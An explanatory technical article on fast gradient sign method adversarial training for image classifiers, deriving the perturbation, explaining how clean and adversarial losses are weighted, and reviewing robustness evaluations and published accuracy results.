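# Fast gradient sign adversarial training and the weighting of clean and adversarial loss

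## What is a fast gradient sign perturbation, and how is a network trained on it?

Fast gradient sign adversarial training is a method for making neural network classifiers harder to fool. A classifier that labels nearly every test image correctly will often mislabel the same images after small, deliberately chosen changes, many of them invisible to a person. The method uses a single gradient to compute such a change for each training input, then trains the network on the changed input, usually alongside the original. When both are used, a mixing weight sets how much each counts toward the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced both the perturbation, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and the training on it.

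### The perturbation

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, scores each possible label, and predicts the label with the highest score. The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on input x when the true label is y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true label. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

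Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights by working back through the layers, and it can continue to the input. The result is the input gradient ∇ₓJ, which has one entry per input value. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased while the weights stayed fixed. Computing this gradient requires the weights, so FGSM is a white-box attack, one that assumes full knowledge of the network.

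*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an input within a small distance ε of the original that the classifier labels differently. FGSM measures that distance by the max norm, which is the largest change to any single input value. With ε = 8/255, all the pixel values can change at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in either direction. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the max norm by arguing that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes below that size.

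The formula follows from a linear approximation. Write η for the perturbation and gᵢ for the i-th entry of ∇ₓJ. Near x, the loss is roughly

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ ηᵢgᵢ.

An attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every ηᵢ between −ε and +ε. No entry of η restricts any other, so the problem splits into one small problem per input value: use +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. That gives

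x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

and a predicted rise in the loss of ε·Σᵢ|gᵢ|. The size of a gradient entry has no effect on how far its pixel moves. Under a max-norm budget there is nothing to save by moving an unimportant pixel less. For images, implementations also clip the result to the valid pixel range.

### Why tiny changes add up

For a linear classifier with score w·x + b, the worst perturbation that changes each input by at most ε moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, that is εmn, which grows in proportion to n even when ε is fixed. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 input values, so changing each by a few brightness steps can change the score substantially.

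Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. With n weights of similar magnitude m, random signs shift the score by roughly εm√n. For 3,072 inputs, the signed perturbation shifts it about 55 times as much. Training on noise is therefore a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network with random changes of ±ε to each pixel and another with uniform noise up to ε, and the networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM inputs, respectively.

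Suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and no bias, and predicts the label from the sign of its score. For the input (1, 1, 1) with true label +1, the score is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the prediction is correct. Lowering the score raises the loss, so the signs of the loss gradient with respect to the input are (−1, +1, −1), the opposite of the weights' signs. Adding ε = 0.5 times these signs gives the perturbed input (0.5, 1.5, 0.5). Its score is 0.25 − 0.45 + 0.10 = −0.1, so the predicted label flips to −1. The score has fallen by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1).

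For a model like this FGSM is exact, in the sense that no other perturbation in the box does more harm. The linearised estimate of the loss can still be off. With the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y·score)), the loss in the example goes from 0.513 to 0.744, while the linear formula predicts 0.714. But the loss only ever rises as the score falls, so the worst perturbation for the score is the worst for the loss as well. One can then write the adversarial loss of logistic regression in closed form:

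log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε·Σᵢ|wᵢ|)).

The 2014 paper's version also multiplies the ε term by y, which is correct only for y = +1. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression that classifies handwritten 3s and 7s. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

FGSM is an approximation for deep networks because they are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the approximation should be good, since designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easy to train. Their main evidence for this linear explanation of adversarial examples was the success of the attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM with ε = 0.25 caused a softmax classifier, a linear model with one score per digit, to misclassify 99.9% of the perturbed digits. A maxout network, a deeper model built from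 piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. Many networks are exactly linear inside regions of the input space and change slope at the borders. If the linear explanation were exactly true, an image and its FGSM version would be in the same region. They were not, and the path between them was markedly less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That is probably too strong, because a path can cross many borders while the slope changes only a little at each, which leaves the signs of the gradient mostly unchanged. Still, the finding means that we should not expect the derivation above to be exact for a deep network, and many of the problems with single-step training result from this inexactness.

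### The training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

minimise over θ the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where δ ranges over the ε-box.

The attacker looks for the perturbation in the box that maximizes the loss, and the trainer adjusts the network's weights to minimize that maximum. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so training uses an estimate, which FGSM obtains in one gradient step. The estimate can be too low but never too high, because it is the loss at a single point in the box and the true maximum is at least as high as the loss at any point there.

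For each batch of training data, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the clean inputs through the network, compute the loss, and backpropagate it to the inputs.
2. Take the sign of each entry of the input gradient, multiply by ε, and add the result to the inputs.
3. Run the perturbed inputs through the network and compute the loss again. This is the adversarial loss; the mixed version adds the clean loss to it with a weight.
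4. Backpropagate to the weights and update them.

Steps 1 and 2 compute new perturbations for every batch, because a perturbation that fooled the network a thousand updates ago may no longer fool it.

FGSM training takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) count one forward and one backward pass per batch for ordinary training, two of each for FGSM training, and eleven of each for training with a ten-step attack. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) likewise equate one epoch (one pass over the data) of FGSM training with two ordinary epochs. A multi-step attack is also hard to parallelize because each step needs the perturbation from the step before, as *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) points out.

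The benefit of the extra steps relative to their added computation depends on the task. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), which trains networks to predict how an environment will change, two- and three-step attacks did not consistently beat FGSM with a random start, which adds noise to the input before computing the attack gradient.

The single backward pass in FGSM may be partly avoidable. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, estimate the input gradient by linear regression from the network's internal activations during the forward pass. Their attack keeps much of FGSM's strength and increases throughput by 532%. That figure covers only producing perturbed inputs, and training would still need a backward pass to compute the weight gradients.

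The update in step 4 treats x_adv as a fixed input, even though the perturbation depends on the weights through the gradient used to compute it. A full derivative of the adversarial loss would include both the weights' effect on the loss at the perturbed input and their effect on the perturbation itself. The second part vanishes because the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps and has no derivative. The update therefore contains no term for how the next attack will differ once the weights have changed.

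Treating the perturbation as a constant when computing the gradient would do no harm if it were the true worst case. Under mild conditions, Danskin's theorem says that the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss with the perturbation fixed at its maximiser. With one FGSM step, this justification is only as good as the linear approximation of the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried differentiable perturbations, such as small rotations of the input or adding the scaled gradient, and found that these regularised the network much less. They suspected that such examples were too easy.

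### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy, which many papers call natural or standard accuracy, is the share of correct answers on unperturbed inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs that a named attack has perturbed within a stated budget.

The standard attack for the purpose is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the clean input or from a random point in the ε-box and repeats a small FGSM step of size s, each time clipping every input value back to within ε of the original:

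x ← clip(x + s · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))).

PGD-10 takes ten such steps. A single step from the clean input with s = ε is the same as FGSM. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow a curved loss, whereas FGSM extrapolates from one point. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

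PGD can still fail, for instance when its step size is badly chosen. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that automatically reduce their step size when progress stalls. One maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a loss that stays the same when all the class scores are multiplied by the same factor. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses 5,000 queries to the network and no gradients. An input counts as robust if all four attacks fail on it. Users have no settings to choose, so they can't weaken the test with bad choices. Researchers still use the same four attacks, as in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training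 data privacy* (2026).

Robust accuracy is almost meaningless unless the attack is named. The following results from Teymourian and colleagues, for one architecture on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, show how much a single network's robust accuracy can differ between attacks.

| Trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 92.94% | 6.72% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
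| FGSM inputs | 83.80% | 69.65% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| PGD-10 inputs | 79.37% | 54.38% | 50.60% | 46.15% |

The second network is no more robust to AutoAttack than the first, which had no defence, yet it would look like the most robust of the three if tested only with FGSM. A successful attack proves that a damaging perturbation exists, but a better attack might also find one for inputs where the first attack failed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and the bound is loose when the attack is weak.

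Published defences have had this problem too. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 points. AutoAttack has since become the common benchmark. By the time *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* appeared in 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences, next to the best known accuracy for each.

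## What does the mixing weight do to the training objective?

Goodfellow and colleagues combined the clean and adversarial losses with a single number α between 0 and 1:

α·J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·J(θ, x_adv, y).

This is a convex combination, meaning both weights are non-negative and add up to one. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary training, and setting α = 0 trains the network on perturbed inputs alone. Anderson and colleagues point out that with α = 0 and a worst-case perturbation in place of FGSM, the objective becomes the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues. They also note that practitioners often use α = 0.5. There is little justification for that value, which Goodfellow and colleagues used in all their experiments as a first guess. It worked well enough that they did not try others.

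Training at α = 0 still limits the loss on clean inputs. The ε-box includes the clean input, so the worst-case loss over the box is an upper bound on the clean loss, and training to reduce the worst-case loss lowers that bound. The loss after a single FGSM step is an upper bound on the clean loss only if the step raises the loss.

In the three-weight example from the previous section, the clean loss is 0.513 and the adversarial loss is 0.744. The mixed loss is therefore 0.5 · 0.513 + 0.5 · 0.744 = 0.629 at α = 0.5, and 0.536 at α = 0.9. Training losses from runs with different α are not comparable, because here a higher α lowers the mixed loss even though the network is the same.

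### The two weight gradients

Training uses the gradient of the mixed loss with respect to the weights, which combines the clean and adversarial gradients in the same proportions as the losses. For logistic regression with label y = +1, the gradient of the loss at an input x is −p·x, where p is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. On the clean input (1, 1, 1), p is 0.401, so the clean gradient is −(0.401, 0.401, 0.401). On the perturbed input (0.5, 1.5, 0.5), p is 0.525, so the adversarial gradient is −(0.262, 0.787, 0.262).

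Each update subtracts the gradient times a learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step from w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) gives (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) − 0.1g, where g is the gradient at w.

| Gradient used | New weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | (0.500, −0.300, 0.200) | 1.000 |
| Clean | (0.540, −0.260, 0.240) | 1.040 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | (0.533, −0.241, 0.233) | 1.007 |
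| Adversarial | (0.526, −0.221, 0.226) | 0.974 |

The clean step increases the sum of absolute weights, and the adversarial step reduces it. An attacker can move the score by at most ε times this sum, so the adversarial step makes the model less sensitive to attack while still improving the fit. The adversarial step reduces the sum because the perturbed input is x − ε·sign(w) when y = +1, which makes the update 0.525·x − 0.262·sign(w). The second term pulls every weight towards zero at the same rate. In this example, the two steps' effects on the sum cancel at α ≈ 0.40. The mixed step reduces the sum when α is below that value and increases it when α is above.

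The two gradients here are about 30 degrees apart. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, studied how this conflict depends on the budget. They measured conflict as the product of the two gradients' lengths, multiplied by one minus the cosine of the angle between them. They proved that under a max-norm budget it grows at most in proportion to d²ε², where d is the number of input values. An upper bound does not show that the conflict grows, so they also trained logistic regressions to tell handwritten ones from twos, with equal weights on the two losses and budgets from 0.05 to 0.3. The measured conflict rose almost quadratically with ε. A weak attack cannot explain this rise, because FGSM is exact for logistic regression.

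Xue and colleagues conclude that the conflict causes training on a weighted average of the clean and adversarial losses to get stuck in poor solutions. I think their finding that the conflict grows is well supported, but their claim that it causes training to get stuck is not.

At a minimum of the mixed loss, the weighted average gradients of the clean and adversarial losses must cancel, so with α = 0.5 the two average gradients have equal length and point in opposite directions. This holds at a poor local minimum as well as at the best attainable compromise, so the angle between the gradients can't be used to distinguish them.

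### The weight as a penalty on input gradients

The mixed objective can also take the form

J(x) + (1 − α)·[J(x_adv) − J(x)],

which is the clean loss plus a penalty on the damage from the attack. This is an identity, with no approximation in it. The linear approximation behind FGSM puts the damage at ε·Σᵢ|gᵢ|, where gᵢ are the entries of the input gradient. Substituting this gives

J(x) + (1 − α)·ε·Σᵢ|gᵢ|.

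To first order, the training objective depends on α and ε only through the product (1 − α)·ε, so training at α = 0.5 with a budget of 8/255 should resemble training on perturbed inputs alone with a budget of 4/255.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves the equal-weights case, where the penalty has weight ε/2. The result also covers other limits on the perturbation. If the attacker's perturbation is limited in Euclidean length, the penalty is on the Euclidean length of the input gradient, and the method becomes double backpropagation, a regulariser that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

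Minimising such a penalty directly requires second derivatives, because the input gradient must be differentiated with respect to the weights. FGSM training avoids them by holding the perturbation fixed during the update. To first order, the resulting weight gradient equals the gradient of the penalty, because the derivative of |gᵢ| is the sign of gᵢ times the derivative of gᵢ. Omitting the term for the attacker's response, described in the previous section, therefore introduces no error at this order.

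The penalty also depends on image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that for many standard architectures the sum of absolute input gradients at initialisation grows with the square root of the number of input values. It would grow in direct proportion if the average weight stayed fixed, as in Goodfellow's linear argument, but standard initialisation gives smaller weights to units with more inputs. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples the number of input values and so doubles the initial penalty, with α and ε unchanged.

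The approximation gets worse as the budget grows. The three settings below have the same product, 0.25, in the three-weight example.

| Clean weight α | Budget ε | First-order mixed loss | Exact mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.613 | 0.621 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.613 | 0.629 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.613 | 0.683 |

The differences come from curvature. If the loss has second derivative κ along the attack direction, the next term in the expansion is ½·(1 − α)·ε²·κ. For a fixed product (1 − α)·ε, this term grows in proportion to ε, so a large budget with a small adversarial weight gives a different objective from a small budget with a large weight. In a deep network, κ can have either sign and can change within the box. A network may have small gradients at the training inputs but steep slopes nearby, so that the penalty is low but the network is still easy to attack.

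Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledged that higher-order terms may dominate for finite perturbations, but their experiments suggested that the first-order term is larger in practice. Penalising gradients also gave some protection against multi-step attacks. The first-order reading is reliable only at small perturbation budgets.

It also gives a meaning to clean weights below zero. With α = −0.2, the adversarial loss gets weight 1.2 and the gradient penalty gets weight 1.2·ε, more than any α between 0 and 1 allows at the same ε. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. It combines three gradients: the clean one, the adversarial one under PGD, and an adversarial one computed after a harmful change to the network's weights. For every batch, it chooses coefficients that sum to one but may be negative.

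The clean coefficient was negative for most batches from the start of training, and soon for nearly all of them. A low clean coefficient is unsurprising, because the coefficients were chosen only for how safely the network classifies perturbed inputs. But fixing it at zero gave less robustness to a 20-step PGD attack than a mildly negative value did. Subtracting some of the clean gradient usually didn't amount to training the network to fail on clean inputs, because the adversarial gradients overlap with the clean gradient and the full update kept a positive component along it.

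### How the penalty differs from weight decay

For logistic regression no approximation is necessary, because the previous section's closed form gives the adversarial loss exactly. Write M = y(w·x + b) for the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct, ‖w‖₁ for the sum of absolute weights, and softplus(z) for log(1 + eᶻ). The mixed objective is then

α·softplus(−M) + (1 − α)·softplus(ε·‖w‖₁ − M).

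Xue and colleagues give the same formula with the names of the weights swapped. It resembles L1 weight decay, a standard regularisation method that minimises softplus(−M) + c·‖w‖₁ for some constant c. Both discourage large weights, but adversarial training puts the ‖w‖₁ term inside the softplus, while weight decay adds it outside.

Weight decay pulls ‖w‖₁ down with strength c for every example, whereas the pull from adversarial training is (1 − α)·ε times the probability of the wrong label on the perturbed input. With α = 0, ε = 0.5 and ‖w‖₁ = 1, the adversarial pull is 0.262 at the example's margin of 0.4, 0.005 at a margin of 5, and 0.462 at a margin of −2. An example that the model already classifies safely therefore adds almost nothing to the adversarial pull, but weight decay still applies its full pull. Goodfellow and colleagues described weight decay as more "worst case" than adversarial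 training for this reason.

*Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization* (2018) reports the related result that, for one-layer models with large samples, FGSM-type training automatically scales the penalty by the noise level, unlike ordinary penalised estimation.

Whether the penalty fades depends on the input's distance from the decision boundary in the max norm, M/‖w‖₁, which stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by a constant. If this distance exceeds ε, scaling up the weights lowers the adversarial loss towards zero and the penalty disappears, but if it is smaller than ε, scaling them up raises the adversarial loss. In the three-weight example, the distance is 0.4 and ε is 0.5, so doubling the weights lowers the clean loss from 0.513 to 0.371 but raises the adversarial loss from 0.744 to 0.798. Goodfellow and colleagues accordingly warned that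 adversarial training makes underfitting worse when a model cannot reach good margins.

With more than two classes, weight decay overestimates the damage from adversarial perturbations even more. It treats each class's score as if it could be perturbed separately, but a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of all the classes at once. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this effect in maxout networks on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but L1 decay on the first layer kept training error above 5% even with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but gave no regularising benefit.

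### What a larger clean weight guarantees

A larger α should favour the clean loss at the expense of the adversarial loss. For exact minimisers, this can be proved just by taking the solutions for two values of α and substituting each into the other's objective.

Let C(θ) and A(θ) be the average clean and adversarial training losses. Take two clean weights α < α′. Suppose that one network minimises the mixed loss at α, with losses C and A, and another minimises it at α′, with losses C′ and A′. Neither network can do better than the other on the other's own objective, so

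α·C + (1 − α)·A ≤ α·C′ + (1 − α)·A′,

α′·C′ + (1 − α′)·A′ ≤ α′·C + (1 − α′)·A.

Adding the two inequalities and dividing by α′ − α gives

C′ − C ≤ A′ − A.

Suppose the larger clean weight gave a higher clean loss, C′ > C. Then A′ > A too, so the first network would have a lower value of both losses than the second. This contradicts the assumption that the second network is a minimiser at α′. Hence C′ ≤ C, so raising α never raises the clean loss. Substituting this into the first inequality gives (1 − α)·(A − A′) ≤ α·(C′ − C) ≤ 0, so A ≤ A′, and raising α never lowers the adversarial loss.

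The proof does not rely on convexity or on the network's architecture. It also shows that the gap A − C never shrinks as α rises. To first order, this gap is ε times the average sum of absolute input gradients. This agrees with the interpretation of the gap as a penalty, since raising α puts less weight on the penalty and so allows larger gradients.

Real training stops after a set number of epochs rather than at an exact minimiser, and two runs with different α can end in unrelated local minima. On linearly separable data, the clean logistic loss has no minimiser, because scaling up the weights of a separating classifier always lowers it. A measured curve that departs from the predicted shape at some α is therefore compatible with the theorem.

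The theorem also concerns losses on the training data, and accuracy on test data can behave differently. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a striking discrepancy between input gradients on the training and test sets, so a penalty that works on the training set may do much less on the test set. Adversarial training can even improve clean performance. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives the exact test error for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and perturbations of limited Euclidean length. Adversarial training lowered the error on clean test inputs when the model had more parameters than training examples, but raised it when data was plentiful.

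A weighted sum may also be unable to reach some compromises between clean and adversarial loss. A network is Pareto optimal if no other network is at least as good on both losses and better on one, and these networks form the Pareto frontier. Every minimiser of the mixed loss with 0 < α < 1 is Pareto optimal, but a Pareto optimal network can fail to minimise the mixed loss for any α. Suppose that only three networks are available, with clean and adversarial losses of (0.2, 1.0), (0.65, 0.65) and (1.0, 0.2). The middle one is Pareto optimal, and someone who wants a balanced network might well prefer it. But no clean weight α selects it, because its mixed loss is always 0.65, while at least one of the other two always has a mixed loss of 0.6 or less.

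This cannot happen when both losses are convex in the weights. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) states that, in the convex setting, no algorithm can outperform a properly chosen weighted sum trained to convergence. Javanmard and colleagues used this property to trace the whole frontier for linear regression with unlimited data. Every point on it is the true coefficient vector shrunk towards zero, and the vector shrinks more as the clean weight falls.

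Neural networks are not convex, so a weighted sum of losses may miss part of the frontier, as *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2021) notes. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that this can happen even in two-layer linear networks. It also calls for a theory of why weighted sums nonetheless perform well in practice. Both papers study networks that learn several tasks, not clean and adversarial losses, so experiments are needed to determine how much the missed compromises matter in adversarial training.

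### Mixed batches and other conventions

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, brought single-step adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and set the balance differently. From each batch of m images they replaced k with perturbed versions and left the other m − k clean. Each image thus appears in one form per update, whereas the original objective uses both forms of every image. Their loss is

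[sum of clean losses + λ·(sum of adversarial losses)] / [(m − k) + λ·k],

where λ is the weight of one perturbed image relative to one clean image. Averaged over random batches, this equals the mixed objective with

α = (m − k) / (m − k + λ·k).

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" used batches of m = 32 images, with k = 16 of them perturbed and a weight of λ = 0.3 on each perturbed image. The perturbed images have a total weight of 0.3 · 16 = 4.8 and the clean ones 16, so the perturbed half of the batch gets 4.8/20.8, or about 23%, of the weight. The clean share, α, is about 0.77. If every image is perturbed (k = m), λ cancels and α is 0. Different pairs of k and λ can give the same α, but a smaller k makes the adversarial gradient noisier because it is averaged over fewer images.

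Batch normalisation rescales a layer's activations by their mean and variance over the current batch, so it matters whether clean and perturbed images share a batch. Kurakin and colleagues found it important to put both kinds in the same batch before each update, which means both are normalised with the same mean and variance. In separate batches, each kind would be normalised with its own, although at test time the network applies one stored set of averages to everything. Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off*, give each kind its own normalisation layers instead.

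Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained with a fixed budget ε became robust only to that ε, so they drew a new value for each image, between 0 and 16 of the 255 brightness steps and about 5.8 on average. This finding is hard to reconcile with the first-order reading, in which ε changes only the strength of the penalty and no particular budget is special, so curvature evidently matters at these budgets.

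Papers differ in how they write the weight, and the same symbol can mean opposite things. In the table, C is the clean loss and A is the adversarial loss.

| Objective | Clean weight α | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| α·C + (1 − α)·A | α | Goodfellow and colleagues; Anderson and colleagues |
| (1 − λ)·C + λ·A | 1 − λ | Xue and colleagues; Kundu and colleagues |
| λ·C + A | λ/(1 + λ) | Javanmard and colleagues |
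| k of m images perturbed, relative weight λ | (m − k)/(m − k + λ·k) | Kurakin and colleagues |

When the weights do not add up to one, as in λ·C + A, the conversion preserves the minimiser but changes the size of the gradient. That objective is (1 + λ) times the mixed loss, so under plain gradient descent, changing λ also changes the effective learning rate. Some objectives have no equivalent α. TRADES, which Teymourian and colleagues include in their comparisons, adds a penalty to the clean loss based on the difference between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs, without using the true label.

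## What happened to accuracy when the weight was varied?

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST using the mixed objective with α = 0.5, their untuned first guess. Its error rate on clean test digits was 0.84%, compared with 0.94% for the same network trained on clean inputs alone. Both versions used dropout, which regularises a network by switching off randomly chosen units during training.

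MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so the improvement amounts to ten digits and could be chance. A larger network gave stronger evidence. Goodfellow and colleagues increased the number of units per layer from 240 to 1,600 because the small network still misclassified some perturbed training digits. Trained on clean digits alone, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a clean error of 1.14%. With the adversarial loss added, four of five training runs ended at 0.77% and the fifth at 0.83%, averaging 0.782%, or about 36 fewer mistakes on the test set than with clean training. Some of the gain may have come from a new stopping rule. Because error on clean held-out digits had levelled off, they chose the length of training by the error on perturbed held-out digits instead.

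Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The new network misclassified slightly more digits, 19.6%, when the perturbations were computed on the original network. An attacker who can use the new network's own gradients should do at least as well as one who can't, so FGSM was probably missing some damaging perturbations. When the new network did misclassify a perturbed digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

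This experiment compared only α = 1 and α = 0.5, so it can't show whether another weight would have worked better.

### A single-step sweep on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues varied the balance on ImageNet by changing k, the number of perturbed images in each batch of 32. They trained Inception v3, an image classifier, and used a close relative of FGSM for both training and testing. The attack finds the class that the network considers least likely for an image, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that makes that class more probable:

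x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y_LL)),

where y_LL is the least likely class. Like FGSM it takes one gradient, but it never uses the true label.

The adversarial shares in the table are calculated on the assumption that the sweep kept λ = 0.3, the relative weight of each perturbed image in the main experiments. The appendix containing the sweep does not state this.

| Perturbed images k, of 32 | Adversarial share 1 − α, if λ = 0.3 | Clean accuracy | Single-step accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Single-step accuracy, ε = 16/255 |
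|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 9.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23.1% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47.4% | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

A small share of adversarial images produces most of the measured gain. Four perturbed images per batch raise accuracy at ε = 16/255 by 36 points, which is 78% of the largest gain at that ε, with no measurable loss of clean accuracy. At ε = 2/255 they give 95% of the largest gain. Going from 16 perturbed images to 32 adds only 0.4 points at ε = 16/255 and lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Kurakin and colleagues chose k = 16 for most of their experiments for this reason.

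If λ was 1 in the sweep, the adversarial shares would be larger, starting at 12.5% for k = 4, but the diminishing returns would remain. Sampling error matters more for small differences in accuracy, since each figure comes from 50,000 validation images and has a standard error of about 0.2 points. The fall in clean accuracy from 78.2% to 76.3% is too large to be sampling error, but the ranking of the last three rows at ε = 16/255 is uncertain.

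The last row probably understates how much training on full-sized perturbations lowers clean accuracy, because most of the randomly drawn perturbation sizes were small. With the distribution that Kurakin and colleagues recommended, about a tenth of the perturbed images change by less than one brightness step per pixel. They also normally trained on clean images alone for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 iterations. Delaying the perturbed images further, by up to 40,000 iterations in total, changed the final clean accuracy by no more than 0.2 points but lowered accuracy under large perturbations by up to 4 points.

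The accuracies under attack have a more serious problem. In the row for k = 16, accuracy is higher at ε = 16/255 than at ε = 2/255. A worst-case attacker allowed the larger ε could always use the smaller perturbation, so true robust accuracy can't rise with ε. The sweep therefore measures resistance to one single-step attack. Networks that Kurakin and colleagues trained this way failed almost completely under an iterative version of that attack.

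A small adversarial share does not always help so much. *Puzzle Mix* (2020), which proposes a way to train on blended images, reports that FGSM error on Tiny-ImageNet fell only from 92.70% to 89.12% and then 86.09% as the probability of perturbing a training image rose from 0 to 0.05 and then 0.10. The paper describes an inverse relationship between clean error and FGSM error, but its figures don't show one at these small shares, where clean error was 37.58%, 37.60% and 37.16%.

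### Overfitting and network size

The adversarial loss improved clean accuracy on MNIST but reduced it on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that it acts as a regulariser, which raises training error but narrows the gap between training and test error. When a dataset has few labelled examples and overfitting is the main problem, the narrower gap outweighs the higher training error, so test error falls. On ImageNet, good networks already had high training error, so a regulariser could increase test error.

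The MNIST results fit this explanation. Adding the adversarial loss reduced clean error by 0.10 percentage points in the small network and by about 0.36 percentage points in the large one, which overfitted more when trained without that loss.

Another result from Kurakin and colleagues fits less well with the explanation that too much regularisation caused the loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet. If that were the cause, removing some of the other regularisers should have recovered part of the loss, but disabling dropout, label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels) or both lowered clean accuracy by another 0.1 to 0.5 points, while raising accuracy on perturbed images by 1 to 1.5 points. Reducing weight decay lowered both accuracies. This doesn't refute the explanation, because different regularisers are not interchangeable, but it suggests that the explanation is incomplete.

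Adversarial training can evidently reduce clean accuracy even on a small dataset. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that FGSM training on CIFAR-10 gave a clean accuracy about six points lower at ε = 8/255 than at 2/255. Kurakin and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that adversarial training does not reduce clean accuracy on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

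A larger network might be able to fit both clean and adversarial inputs. When Kurakin and colleagues added two blocks of layers to Inception v3, the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training shrank from 0.8 to 0.6 points, a change about the size of the sampling error. Accuracy under attack improved more clearly, from 73.5% to 75.4% at ε = 2/255. They also varied the network's width from half to twice the usual number of filters. With adversarial training, wider networks consistently kept a larger fraction of their clean accuracy under attack, and at double width they kept nearly all of it under single-step attacks. Without adversarial training, that fraction peaked at an intermediate width.

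### Multi-step training at fixed weights

Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterative attacks, but this did not improve robustness and significantly reduced clean accuracy. Later researchers had more success with multi-step training, and they ran the sweeps that used stronger test attacks.

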